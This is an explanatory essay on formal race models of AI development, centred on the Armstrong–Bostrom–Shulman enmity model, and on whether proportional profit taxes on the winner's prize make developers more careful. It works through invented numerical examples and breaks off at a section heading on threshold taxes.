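# Prize size, profit taxes and safety in formal models of AI development races

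## Race models, payoffs and profit taxes

A race model is a mathematical game in which developers compete to finish a technology first and can gain speed by giving up safety. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study why companies might rush to develop advanced artificial intelligence even though they all fear it could cause a disaster. In many of the models, developers rush because winning pays much more than losing. If that is right, a government might make the race safer by taxing part of the winnings.

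The players in a race model are usually companies and sometimes countries. Each decides how careful to be. Taking less care makes a player faster and more likely to finish first, but it also raises the chance of a disaster that hurts everybody. The modeller gives each player a number, called the payoff, for each way the race can end. Payoffs can stand for money alone or for anything else a player cares about, such as staying alive.

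The prize is what the winner gets beyond what it would have had anyway. The payoff gap is the difference between the winner's payoff and a loser's when no disaster happens. The gap is larger than the prize if a company that loses the race also loses customers it had before, and smaller if it benefits from the winner's technology.

### A race between two firms

This example has two firms, A and B, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and a disaster leaves both firms with 0. Each firm chooses to be careful or hurried. Only a hurried winner can cause a disaster, and it does so a quarter of the time. A hurried firm always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

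If both are careful, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. If only A hurries, it is certain to win and has a three in four chance of surviving, so it expects 75. B then expects three quarters of 20, which is 15. If both hurry, each expects three quarters of 60, which is 45.

| | B careful | B hurried |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 60, B 60 | A 15, B 75 |
| **A hurried** | A 75, B 15 | A 45, B 45 |

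A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms taking care is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 60 to 75 by hurrying. If both hurry, neither has a reason to switch, since a firm that slowed down alone would drop from 45 to 15. So both firms hurry, run a one-in-four risk of disaster, and get 45 each instead of the 60 they would get if both took care.

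If the loser's payoff rises from 20 to 70 and nothing else changes, the payoff gap shrinks from 80 to 30. Two careful firms then expect 85 each, while a firm that hurries alone still expects only 75, so mutual care becomes a Nash equilibrium. The smaller gap does not guarantee care, however, because mutual hurry remains an equilibrium too. A firm facing a hurried rival expects 63.75 if it hurries and 52.5 if it does not.

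The bad equilibrium survives because the careful firm gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer, as the hurried rival wins and the risk is a quarter either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this central to its account of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In that model, the shared catastrophe does not affect either side's choice between moving and waiting, because waiting does not protect a side from the other's mistakes.

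It is hard to tell from industry leaders' statements which of the two versions resembles the real industry. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Those answers fit both a firm that would cheat on a pause whenever it could get away with it and a firm that would willingly stay paused if it could trust its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, a firm's choice depends on how large the danger is relative to the profits from further development. When the danger is relatively low, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When it is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival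 stops.

The payoff gap between winning and losing should be judged against how much the firm would lose in a disaster. A gap of 80 is large if winning is worth 100 more than disaster, but trivial if it is worth a million more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) defines enmity as the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Enmity is 0 for a team that does not mind losing and 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as disaster. In the example, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

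### Turning speed into chances of winning

The example assumed that a hurried firm always beats a careful one. Most contests are less certain than that, and modellers handle the uncertainty with a contest success function, a formula that turns each player's effort or speed into a probability of winning. A common version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, is

P(A wins) = x^k / (x^k + y^k),

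where x is A's effort, y is B's, and k measures decisiveness: how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Suppose A puts in twice B's effort. With k = 0 effort is irrelevant and the race is a coin toss. With k = 1, A wins two times in three, and with k = 3, eight times in nine. As k grows without limit, the firm with any lead at all is certain to win.

Another version works with the difference between the players instead of the ratio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of a frontrunner and a laggard, gives the frontrunner's chance when both sides pause as

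P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability and σ is the degree of technological uncertainty. A lead equal to σ wins 73% of the time. Halve the uncertainty and the same lead wins 88% of the time. Mathematically this is Tullock's formula again, with the lead measured as the difference between the logarithms of the two efforts and with k equal to 1/σ. The formula can also divide the spoils instead of picking a single winner: in the leading example of *Racing to Ruin*, it sets each firm's share of a prize.

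Uncertainty about the winner changes the temptation to cut corners. Go back to the two firms and suppose that hurrying against a careful rival now wins with probability p, where it used to win for certain. Write W for the winner's payoff, L for the loser's, G for the gap between them, and d for the chance that a hurried winner causes a disaster, which is still worth 0. Staying careful brings L + G/2. Hurrying brings p(1 − d)W + (1 − p)L, which simplifies to L + pG − pdW. So hurrying pays when

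(p − ½) × G > p × d × W.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. The right side is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by what a firm about to win would lose in a disaster. With the original numbers (G = 80, W = 100, d = ¼ and p = 1), the left side is 40 and the right side is 25, so the firm hurries. If hurrying raises the chance of winning only to 70%, the left side is 16 and the right side is 17.5, so the firm stays careful even though the payoff gap is the same.

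G can grow because losing gets worse, which raises only the left side of the formula, or because winning gets better, which raises W as well and gives the firm more to lose in a disaster. In the second case, if the chance of disaster is low enough, the temptation still outweighs the added loss, but the effect is weaker.

### From patent races to AI races

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, trace their race model to economic models of research competition by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In these models, each firm decides once how much to invest in research. Spending more makes discovery more likely at any given moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the reward, typically a patent. If each firm's discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, its chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all firms'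 rates, which is the Tullock formula with k = 1. Later models let firms observe one another's progress, so a firm that was behind could leap ahead or become discouraged.

A firm that loses a patent race loses its research budget and the patent it hoped for. Society may pay for a good deal of duplicated research, but it gets the invention sooner. The winner's haste does no further damage to the loser, whereas in AI race models it can. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard rate, or the rate at which disaster occurs given that it has not occurred yet, depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

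This gives even a purely selfish firm some reason for restraint, but not enough, because its own lost profits are only part of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms ignore every other cost of a disaster, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms considered wider social losses.

### Proportional and progressive profit taxes

A profit tax falls on what a company earns after expenses. A proportional, or flat, tax takes the same share of every firm's profit. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* describes most national corporate taxes as flat, with an average official rate of 20.2% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under a progressive tax, the average rate rises with profit. In the proposal's hypothetical example, OpenAI earns $100 billion and pays 30% or more, while a small business pays 20%.

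The average rate is total tax divided by total profit. The marginal rate is the tax on the next dollar of profit. The two are equal under a proportional tax but can differ under a progressive one, such as a tax of 20% on the first $50 billion of profit and 40% on everything above that.

| Profit | Tax at a flat 20% | Progressive tax | Average rate (progressive) | Marginal rate (progressive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
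| $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 20% | 20% |
| $60 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion | 23% | 40% |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 30% | 40% |

The higher rate applies only to profit above the threshold, so the $60 billion firm has a marginal rate of 40% but an average rate of 23%. A tax with only one rate can also be progressive if it starts at a threshold. Excess-profit and windfall taxes work this way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines them as taxes on returns above some level of ordinary profit.

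The marginal tax rate matters most when a firm is deciding whether to pursue another $1 billion. In a race, the choice is mostly between outcomes that are very far apart, so the total tax on each outcome matters more. If the winner earns $100 billion and the loser $10 billion, the difference before tax is $90 billion. The flat tax leaves them with $80 billion and $8 billion, a difference of $72 billion. The progressive tax leaves them with $70 billion and $8 billion, a difference of $62 billion.

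### The argument for taxing the prize

The case for using such a tax to make AI development safer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A larger payoff gap makes developers less careful.
2. A profit tax narrows the payoff gap.
3. So a profit tax makes developers more careful.

The first premise has plenty of support outside the tax debate. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy may be incompatible with safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a formal model to reach the related conclusion that impatience and the risk labs impose on one another do not fully explain how fast racing labs go, and that competition for the prize explains the rest.

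The full argument is harder to find in print. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri made a version of it in 2020, calling for a tax on AI to reduce what contestants stand to win. It also underlies the Windfall Clause, a commitment by firms to give away a set share of any extremely large AI profits. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* lists making the race less intense among the clause's primary motivations.

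The tax proposals of 2026 mostly have other aims. Windfall Trust wants to protect government revenue and counter the concentration of profits, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess windfall clauses and other instruments for efficiency and equity. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) comes somewhat closer, because it includes a windfall profits tax and lists discouraging speculative investment and checking corporate power among the purposes of AI taxes in general. Ramzanali also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A profit tax could therefore affect their behaviour today only through the profits they expect later.

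Faivre and Cen think windfall taxes may suit the catastrophic risks of very large models, because they reach the firms that gain most from building them. They caution, however, that a profit tax does not distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and so puts no price on any particular harm. This is a serious problem if the tax is meant to work like a pollution tax, but it matters less for the two-premise argument, which relies on shrinking the reward for coming first.

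Gordon and Patel raise a more serious problem in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* when they write that taxing a true windfall "leaves the investment behind it intact". If that held for the profits of an AI race, the tax would raise money without changing how firms compete. But a windfall in the strict sense comes as a surprise, whereas firms in a race invest because they expect the prize. The objection still has some force, because a firm that cares only about profit, and faces a tax that takes the same share of every possible profit, will rank its options just as it did before.

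Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, prefer to leave the prize unchanged and offer tax credits for safety research, so that safety research becomes profitable without making capability research unprofitable. A model summarised by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, suggests that taxing the inputs to AI can backfire, because when few firms are competing, extra resources may lead them to spend more on safety as well as on capability.

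The weak point in the two-premise argument is the word "gap", which can change meaning between the premises. In the second premise, it naturally refers to the gap in dollars, which both taxes in the table reduce. The first premise depends on the gap relative to what a disaster would cost the firm, and a tax can reduce the dollar gap without changing that ratio.

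## How the gap between winning and losing sets safety

Armstrong and colleagues published the model that ties safety most directly to this ratio, first in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. The model is short and very simple, and several later models extend it.

### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability c, meaning how fast it could build the AI if it took no safety precautions. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

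score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore cost speed one for one. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety of 0.9 runs a 10% risk.

If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which is the same between all teams. Before anyone knows whether the AI is safe, a winner with safety s expects a payoff of s, and each loser expects (1 − e)s.

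### Why the leader's safety is Δ/e

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and let Δ be the difference in capability between the most capable team (the leader) and the next most capable (the runner-up). If both start at full safety, the runner-up can overtake the leader by cutting its safety by slightly more than Δ. The leader can then retake the lead with a small cut of its own. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

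To find where the ratchet stops, look at the runner-up's choice when the leader's safety is s. The runner-up wins only if its own safety is below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from overtaking is just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. A winner's expected payoff equals its safety, so the leader goes right up to that limit, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

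With a lead of 0.2, three levels of enmity give these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

At an enmity of 0.8, the runner-up could win only by dropping its safety below 0.05, which would leave it less than a 5% chance of enjoying its victory. Losing is already worth 0.05 to it (0.2 × 0.25), so it has no reason to go that low. The race therefore settles at a three in four chance of disaster. Both teams do far better when enmity is low. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 1, even though a safe win is worth the same in every row.

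The leader cannot be any more careful without losing to a less careful team, because the runner-up is close behind and also cutting corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the runner-up's safety as (1 − e) × Δ/e, which comes to 0.05, 0.3 and 0.8 in the three rows. At those levels the two scores are equal and the leader barely wins.

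An even more reckless runner-up could lower the leader's safety further, and the result might still be a Nash equilibrium. At an enmity of 0.4, the runner-up might choose a safety level of 0.1 and the leader 0.3. But the runner-up gains nothing by this, and it would do worse if the leader were more careful than expected. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model, where luck also affects who wins, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks to zero.

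Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum of 1, but the gain is small when the lead is small. With a lead of 0.01, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises safety from 0.0125 to 0.025, so the chance of disaster falls from 98.75% to 97.5%. If the two best teams are level, safety is zero at any enmity above zero. Once enmity is no greater than the lead, reducing it further has no effect, because the leader is already taking every precaution.

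### Enmity in money

Real payoffs do not come on a scale from 0 to 1. Let W be the payoff from winning, L the payoff from losing and D the payoff from disaster, in any unit. Subtract D from all three, so that disaster is worth 0, and then divide by W − D, so that winning is worth 1. Neither step changes what a team prefers, since it is only a change of starting point and unit. Losing is now worth (L − D)/(W − D). In the model losing is worth 1 − e, which gives the ratio that defined enmity earlier:

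e = (W − L) / (W − D).

Here are five invented races, all with a lead of 0.2:

| Winning (W) | Losing (L) | Disaster (D) | Payoff gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 800 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 20 | −900 | 80 | 0.08 | 1 |

The top row has the payoffs of the earlier two-firm example. Multiplying the payoffs for winning and losing by ten leaves safety at 0.25. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same property: when disaster is worth 0, multiplying the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor doesn't change anyone's behavior. The race with the smallest payoffs is the most dangerous because the loser gets only a tenth of what the winner gets. In the bottom row, the gap is 80, as in the top row,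 but disaster is so bad that the leader takes full precautions.

So the size of the prize affects safety but does not determine it by itself. If winning becomes more valuable while the values of losing and disaster stay the same, enmity rises, as long as losing is better than disaster. When losing is worth 20 and disaster 0, enmity is 0.5 if winning is worth 40, 0.8 if it is worth 100 and 0.9 if it is worth 200. The increase slows because enmity cannot exceed 1. If disaster is worth −900 instead, enmity is only 0.16 when winning is worth 200, and winning has to be worth almost 1,000 before enmity reaches 0.5.

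Much therefore depends on D. A company that considers only its own money cannot lose much more than everything it owns, so its D may be close to zero even if the disaster kills people. Bova and colleagues note that the model also applies to disasters that are not existential. For example, a disaster could lead to a complete ban on the technology, which would wipe out every firm's gains from it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the 2013 payoffs do not let the harm from a disaster exceed the benefit of winning, so that losing control of an AI can be no worse than being subordinated to a rival. Its own model gives a safe win 1, a safe loss 1 − a and a disaster −C, where a is the winner's advantage and C can be arbitrarily large. But the formula converts these payoffs into an enmity, e, of a/(1 + C), so the 2013 model can represent an extremely harmful disaster with a very low e. Even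 if the winner takes everything (a = 1), a disaster with C = 4 gives an enmity of 0.2, which the 2013 model can handle.

In the newer model, a and C affect the conditions for pausing only through this ratio. For example, suppose two states are equally capable, a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and technological uncertainty σ is 0.2. Each state will join a rival's pause if enmity is below about 0.57, and will pause even while its rival races if enmity is below about 0.32. Between those two figures, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

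### Hatred, recklessness and market size

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe enmity as the opportunity cost of losing, which can be high because of existing rivalry or because the technology brings a very large advantage. A team can therefore have high enmity without disliking anyone. Two companies run by old friends, for example, could have an enmity of 0.9 if the winner took nearly the whole market. During the Second World War, the US government set aside some of the concerns of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos Laboratory, because it feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Presumably it would have taken fewer risks if Britain had been the one building a bomb. A state developing a new fighter jet is unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because it loses fairly little by coming second.

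Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, which would mean that teams prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model in which enmity is exactly 1, because states regard decisive defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. The paper says this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, but that correcting the assumption could make states somewhat more tempted to defect and race, especially if the chance of catastrophe is low. Racing is less frightening when defeat is less terrible. Lower enmity may therefore make teams more willing to enter a race, even though it makes them more careful within one.

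The leader that accepts a 75% chance of disaster does so because a more cautious leader would lose to an even more careless rival, so enmity is not a taste for danger either. The payoffs reflect attitudes to risk, because they are utilities and need not be proportional to dollars. Suppose winning brings $100 billion, losing $25 billion and disaster nothing. If a firm values every dollar equally, its enmity is 0.75. A more risk-averse firm might have a utility equal to the square root of its money in billions, so that the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and its enmity is only 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would be 0.27 in a race between firms of the first kind and 0.4 in a race between risk-averse ones.

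A large market does not imply high enmity, as the race with payoffs of 1,000 and 900 shows.

### What μ and the number of teams do

μ and n affect the leader's safety, Δ/e, only by changing how large a lead the best team is likely to have. The average gap between the two most capable teams is μ/(n + 1). When μ is 1, that is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is exactly average, the leader's safety is 0.42 with two teams and 0.21 with five.

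μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake a fully careful leader of the highest possible capability by giving up little more than a tenth of full safety. If μ is 10, a team that abandons all precautions gains just one point on a scale of ten, so most races have a clear winner whatever anyone does about safety. Armstrong and colleagues think that μ depends largely on the technology and is hard to influence, but suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They are more hopeful about enmity, which they think teams could reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

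Adding teams makes the race more dangerous on average, because the top two are then more likely to be close in capability. But when every team knows every team's capability, a newcomer that ranks third doesn't change the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no one's, including their own. Lower enmity reduces the danger in those cases too.

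### Relaxing the assumptions

If we drop the assumption that the leader and the runner-up have equal enmity, only the runner-up's enmity determines the leader's safety, because only it appears in the condition for overtaking. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the leader has an enmity of 0.2 and the runner-up has one of 0.8. The leader would not much mind losing to a careful rival, but its rival is reckless, so it cuts its safety to 0.25 to stay in front. If the two enmities were swapped, the leader would take full precautions. In a race like this, making defeat less bad for the runner-up could improve safety a great deal, but doing the same for the leader would have no effect.

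The same reasoning applies to teams that fear disaster to different degrees, since a team that fears it less has a higher D and so a higher enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of democracies and autocracies, suggesting that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster because they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. It is a guess that democracies would be more careful in a technology race, but the mechanism works for any pair of rivals in which one fears disaster less.

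Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In real projects, losers as well as winners often run risky tests during development. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and find that both sides then take fewer precautions. A team's caution still slows it down just as much, but the team now has less control over the outcome. In the version where nobody knows anyone's capability, safety below the ceiling is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ), where e is enmity and γ is the winner's share of influence over the risk. If winner and loser have equal influence, safety falls by 40% at an enmity of 0.8, but by only 10% at an enmity of 0.2. The original assumption may therefore understate the danger of high-enmity races.

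Another assumption is that each lab chooses its level of safety once, at the start. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise a lot if the lab's leaders come to believe their current work could cause an existential catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues had acknowledged in a footnote that one could model the race as a process over time, but thought the simple version was enough to gain useful insights.

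Adding time to a model can change the results considerably. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the states' enmity and capability, whereas Δ/e implies that it always is. If enmity is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the state is only somewhat behind, it gambles on a risky version, and the danger falls if it catches up. The paper compares a state in this second position to a runner who is far enough behind to need a shortcut but close enough for one to work.

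Even with this change, greater enmity in Stafford and colleagues' model either makes a disaster more likely or makes no difference. The claim that less enmity means more safety therefore seems more robust than the exact formula Δ/e.

The 2013 model is harder to reconcile with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the harm from a shared catastrophe has no effect on the choice between moving and waiting. The results differ because the models differ in who controls the risk. In that paper's main model, safety improves at a fixed rate that is the same for every player. In the 2013 model, a runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader, so overtaking makes disaster more likely and the runner-up has to weigh that harm. Which model is more realistic depends on how much labs can affect the safety of their own systems.

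### Is it really a race, and is it about AI?

One commenter on LessWrong objected that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that one could replace "AI" with an easy way to bioengineer anything, or with a "super death ray of doom". Another replied that those technologies lack the key feature that a safe winner takes everything and an unsafe one ruins everybody. But the model does not require the winner to take everything, since losers get 1 − e, and the first commenter thought it fitted the race for nuclear weapons rather well. The second commenter eventually conceded that the model could fit many problems, but still suspected that AI fitted it more naturally than most.

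The model's generality does not seem like much of a flaw. Armstrong and colleagues say it applies to other technologies with a large advantage to finishing first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use their own model for biological weapons as well as AI. But because the model is general, it does not provide values for e, μ or Δ for AI in particular.

In a related exchange about the term "arms race", one commenter argued that each side in an arms race tries to stay ahead all the time in case of a fight, whereas developing superintelligence is a race to a finish line. Another answered that AI companies already benefit from having the best system at each stage. The 2013 model describes a race to a finish line, with no payoff for being ahead halfway, so it leaves out any reason to hurry that comes from sales along the way.

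Another commenter questioned whether speed and safety conflict, arguing that a team that carelessly adds new programs to its system will end up with one in which useless and malicious programs thrive. Firms also have a reason to be careful because a reputation for accidents may lose them customers, although they may try to hide the accidents instead. These points limit the model's scope but don't refute it. Teams will take precautions that also improve their product at any level of enmity, so the variable s is best read as covering only the precautions that slow a team down.

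One commenter in the thread also reasoned that if fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the danger, we should hope for a monopoly rich enough to buy its smaller rivals and hire most AI researchers. That follows from the model, but only because disaster is the only harm in it. The model leaves out the harm a monopoly's power might do to customers or citizens.

More recently, Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether the real payoffs create a race at all. Grace argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer, however firmly the people involved believe they are racing. If a safe win were no better than a safe loss, enmity would be zero and the model would predict full safety. But developers act on the payoffs they believe in. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, warns that leaders and intellectuals who publicly describe AI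 as winner-take-all may make cooperation harder. The formula for enmity suggests one way this could happen, because a team convinced that the loser gets nothing will cut its safety accordingly, even if losing would actually leave it quite well off.

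## What proportional and progressive taxes do to the gap

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a tax in their model, so the tax calculations below are this text's own, except where it credits a named source. They all use the same method: work out what a firm keeps after tax if it wins, if it loses and if there is a disaster, then put those three amounts into the formula for enmity,

e = (W − L) / (W − D).

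The leader's safety is Δ/e, so it takes more precautions if enmity (e) falls. For now, we assume that the payoffs are profits after research costs and that the firms gain nothing from how the government spends the revenue.

### A flat tax on every outcome

In the invented race used earlier, winning is worth 100, losing 20 and disaster 0. Suppose these payoffs consist entirely of money and the government takes a share t of every firm's profit. A winner keeps (1 − t)W, a loser keeps (1 − t)L, and a firm still has nothing after a disaster. So

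e = [(1 − t)W − (1 − t)L] / [(1 − t)W] = (W − L) / W.

The tax rate cancels out. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Tax rate | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Payoff gap | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

A 90% proportional tax shrinks the gap in money from 80 to 8, but the leader still accepts a 75% chance of disaster. The formula breaks down only at 100%, because every outcome is then worth nothing and the firms have no reason to prefer one to another.

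The tax has no effect because it reduces what the runner-up could win by overtaking and what it could lose in the same proportion. In the earlier two-firm example, a 50% tax halves both the gain from hurrying, from 40 to 20, and the loss from the extra risk, from 25 to 12.5, so the firm still hurries.

Economists have found similar neutrality in other decisions. According to *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry* (2000), a proportional tax does not affect whether a risk-neutral person becomes an entrepreneur if the tax system gives full relief for losses. Avi-Yonah (2022), in *Corporate taxation to curb monopoly power*, argues that a monopolist would still gain from its monopoly profits if a tax took 99% of them. In the race model, firms would compete for the remaining 1% just as recklessly as for the whole.

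Bova and colleagues get the same result in a special case of their Windfall Clause model. In that model, the winner gives a share τ of its prize to good causes, which multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc),

where e_wc is 0 if firms value the donations as much as a win of their own and 1 if they value them no more than a disaster. When e_wc is 1, the whole expression equals 1 and the clause does nothing for safety. The improvement they find in other cases therefore comes from the value that firms place on the donations.

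Neutrality also depends on how firms value money. It still holds for the risk-averse firms described earlier, whose utility was the square root of their money, because the tax shrinks every square root by the same factor. It fails for a firm whose utility is the logarithm of 1 plus its money in billions. Such a firm cares a lot about its first few billion and much less about going from 20 billion to 100 billion. A 50% tax raises its enmity from 0.34 to 0.39, because the tax moves both outcomes into a range where extra money matters more to the firm.

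### Disaster losses that a tax does not reduce

The people who run a company can lose more than their profits in a disaster. They might die, go to prison or lose people they love, and a profit tax doesn't reduce these losses. Some race models account for them by giving disaster a negative payoff, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* does for what it calls systemic ruin.

Let d be the size of the untaxed loss, so that D = −d. (In the two-firm example, d was a probability.) After a proportional tax, enmity is

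e = (1 − t)(W − L) / [(1 − t)W + d].

The tax now shrinks the whole of the numerator but only part of the denominator. If the untaxed loss is 100 and the other payoffs are as before, a lead of 0.2 gives:

| Tax rate | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Disaster | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | −100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 75 | 15 | −100 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | −100 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
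| 75% | 25 | 5 | −100 | 0.16 | 1 |

A 50% tax cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%. The firms gain less from winning but fear disaster just as much, so taxing the prize has the effect its supporters would hope for.

How well the tax works depends on d, the untaxed loss from a disaster. If d is 10, a 50% tax lowers enmity from 0.73 to 0.67. If d is 900, the same tax cuts enmity almost in half, from 0.08 to 0.04. With a lead of 0.2, this second reduction doesn't improve safety, because a leader facing a loss that large already takes every precaution. With a lead of 0.02, it nearly doubles the leader's safety, from 0.25 to 0.475. The tax therefore helps most in a close race between firms that are very afraid of disaster, and does little for firms that consider only their finances.

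### Rewards that a tax does not reach

Winning may also bring things that never appear in a company's accounts, such as fame or power. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public as meaning that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. A tax on Anthropic's profits would not take away that control, which would be worth far more if Anthropic won the race.

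Suppose winning brings 100 in profit plus an untaxed benefit, V, worth another 100 to the firm's leaders. Losing brings 50 in profit, and disaster brings nothing. Before tax, enmity is (200 − 50)/200, or 0.75. A 50% tax leaves the winner with 50 in profit and the full untaxed benefit, for a total of 150, and leaves the loser with 25. This raises enmity to (150 − 25)/150, or 0.83. With a lead of 0.2, the leading firm's safety falls from 0.27 to 0.24.

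The tax makes the race more dangerous even though it narrows the payoff gap from 150 to 125. It takes half of the loser's payoff but only a quarter of the winner's. The loser's payoff discourages the runner-up from gambling, so halving it makes a gamble more attractive. As the tax rate approaches 100%, enmity approaches 1. At 100%, the firms would be racing purely for power, and the loser would get nothing.

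### Weighing fear of disaster against love of power

A real developer might have both an untaxed loss from disaster and an untaxed benefit from winning. In that case, its enmity after a proportional tax is

e = [(1 − t)(W − L) + V] / [(1 − t)W + V + d].

Setting t to 0 gives enmity before the tax. To find when the tax lowers enmity, require the taxed fraction to be smaller than the untaxed one, multiply both sides by the two denominators and cancel whatever appears on both sides. That leaves

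t × V × W < t × (W − L) × (V + d).

Dividing by t and subtracting V(W − L) from both sides gives the condition

d(W − L) > L × V.

This condition does not depend on the tax rate, so a tax that raises enmity at 10% raises it even more at 90%. If the untaxed loss and the untaxed benefit are both zero, the two sides of the condition are equal and the tax is neutral, as before.

We can also think of the firms as running two races at once, one for money and one for everything else. Enmity is (W − L)/W in the money race and V/(V + d) in the other. Overall enmity is a weighted average of the two, with the winner's after-tax profit as the weight on the money race. A tax reduces that weight, so it moves overall enmity towards V/(V + d).

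For example, if V and d are both 100, enmity in the race for everything else is 0.5. When the loser earns 20, enmity in the race for money is 0.8, and a 50% tax lowers overall enmity from 0.60 to 0.56. When the loser earns 80, enmity in the race for money is 0.2, and the same tax raises overall enmity from 0.40 to 0.44. The developers' fears and ambitions are the same in both cases, but competition for profit worsens the rivalry in the first and softens it in the second.

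So a proportional tax looks best when losers do badly financially and developers fear disaster more than they want power. It can backfire if losing is quite profitable and developers mainly want power. It is hard to tell which description fits the AI industry, because V and d depend on the private motives of a few executives, who have reason to play down their interest in power.

### Taxes with a threshold

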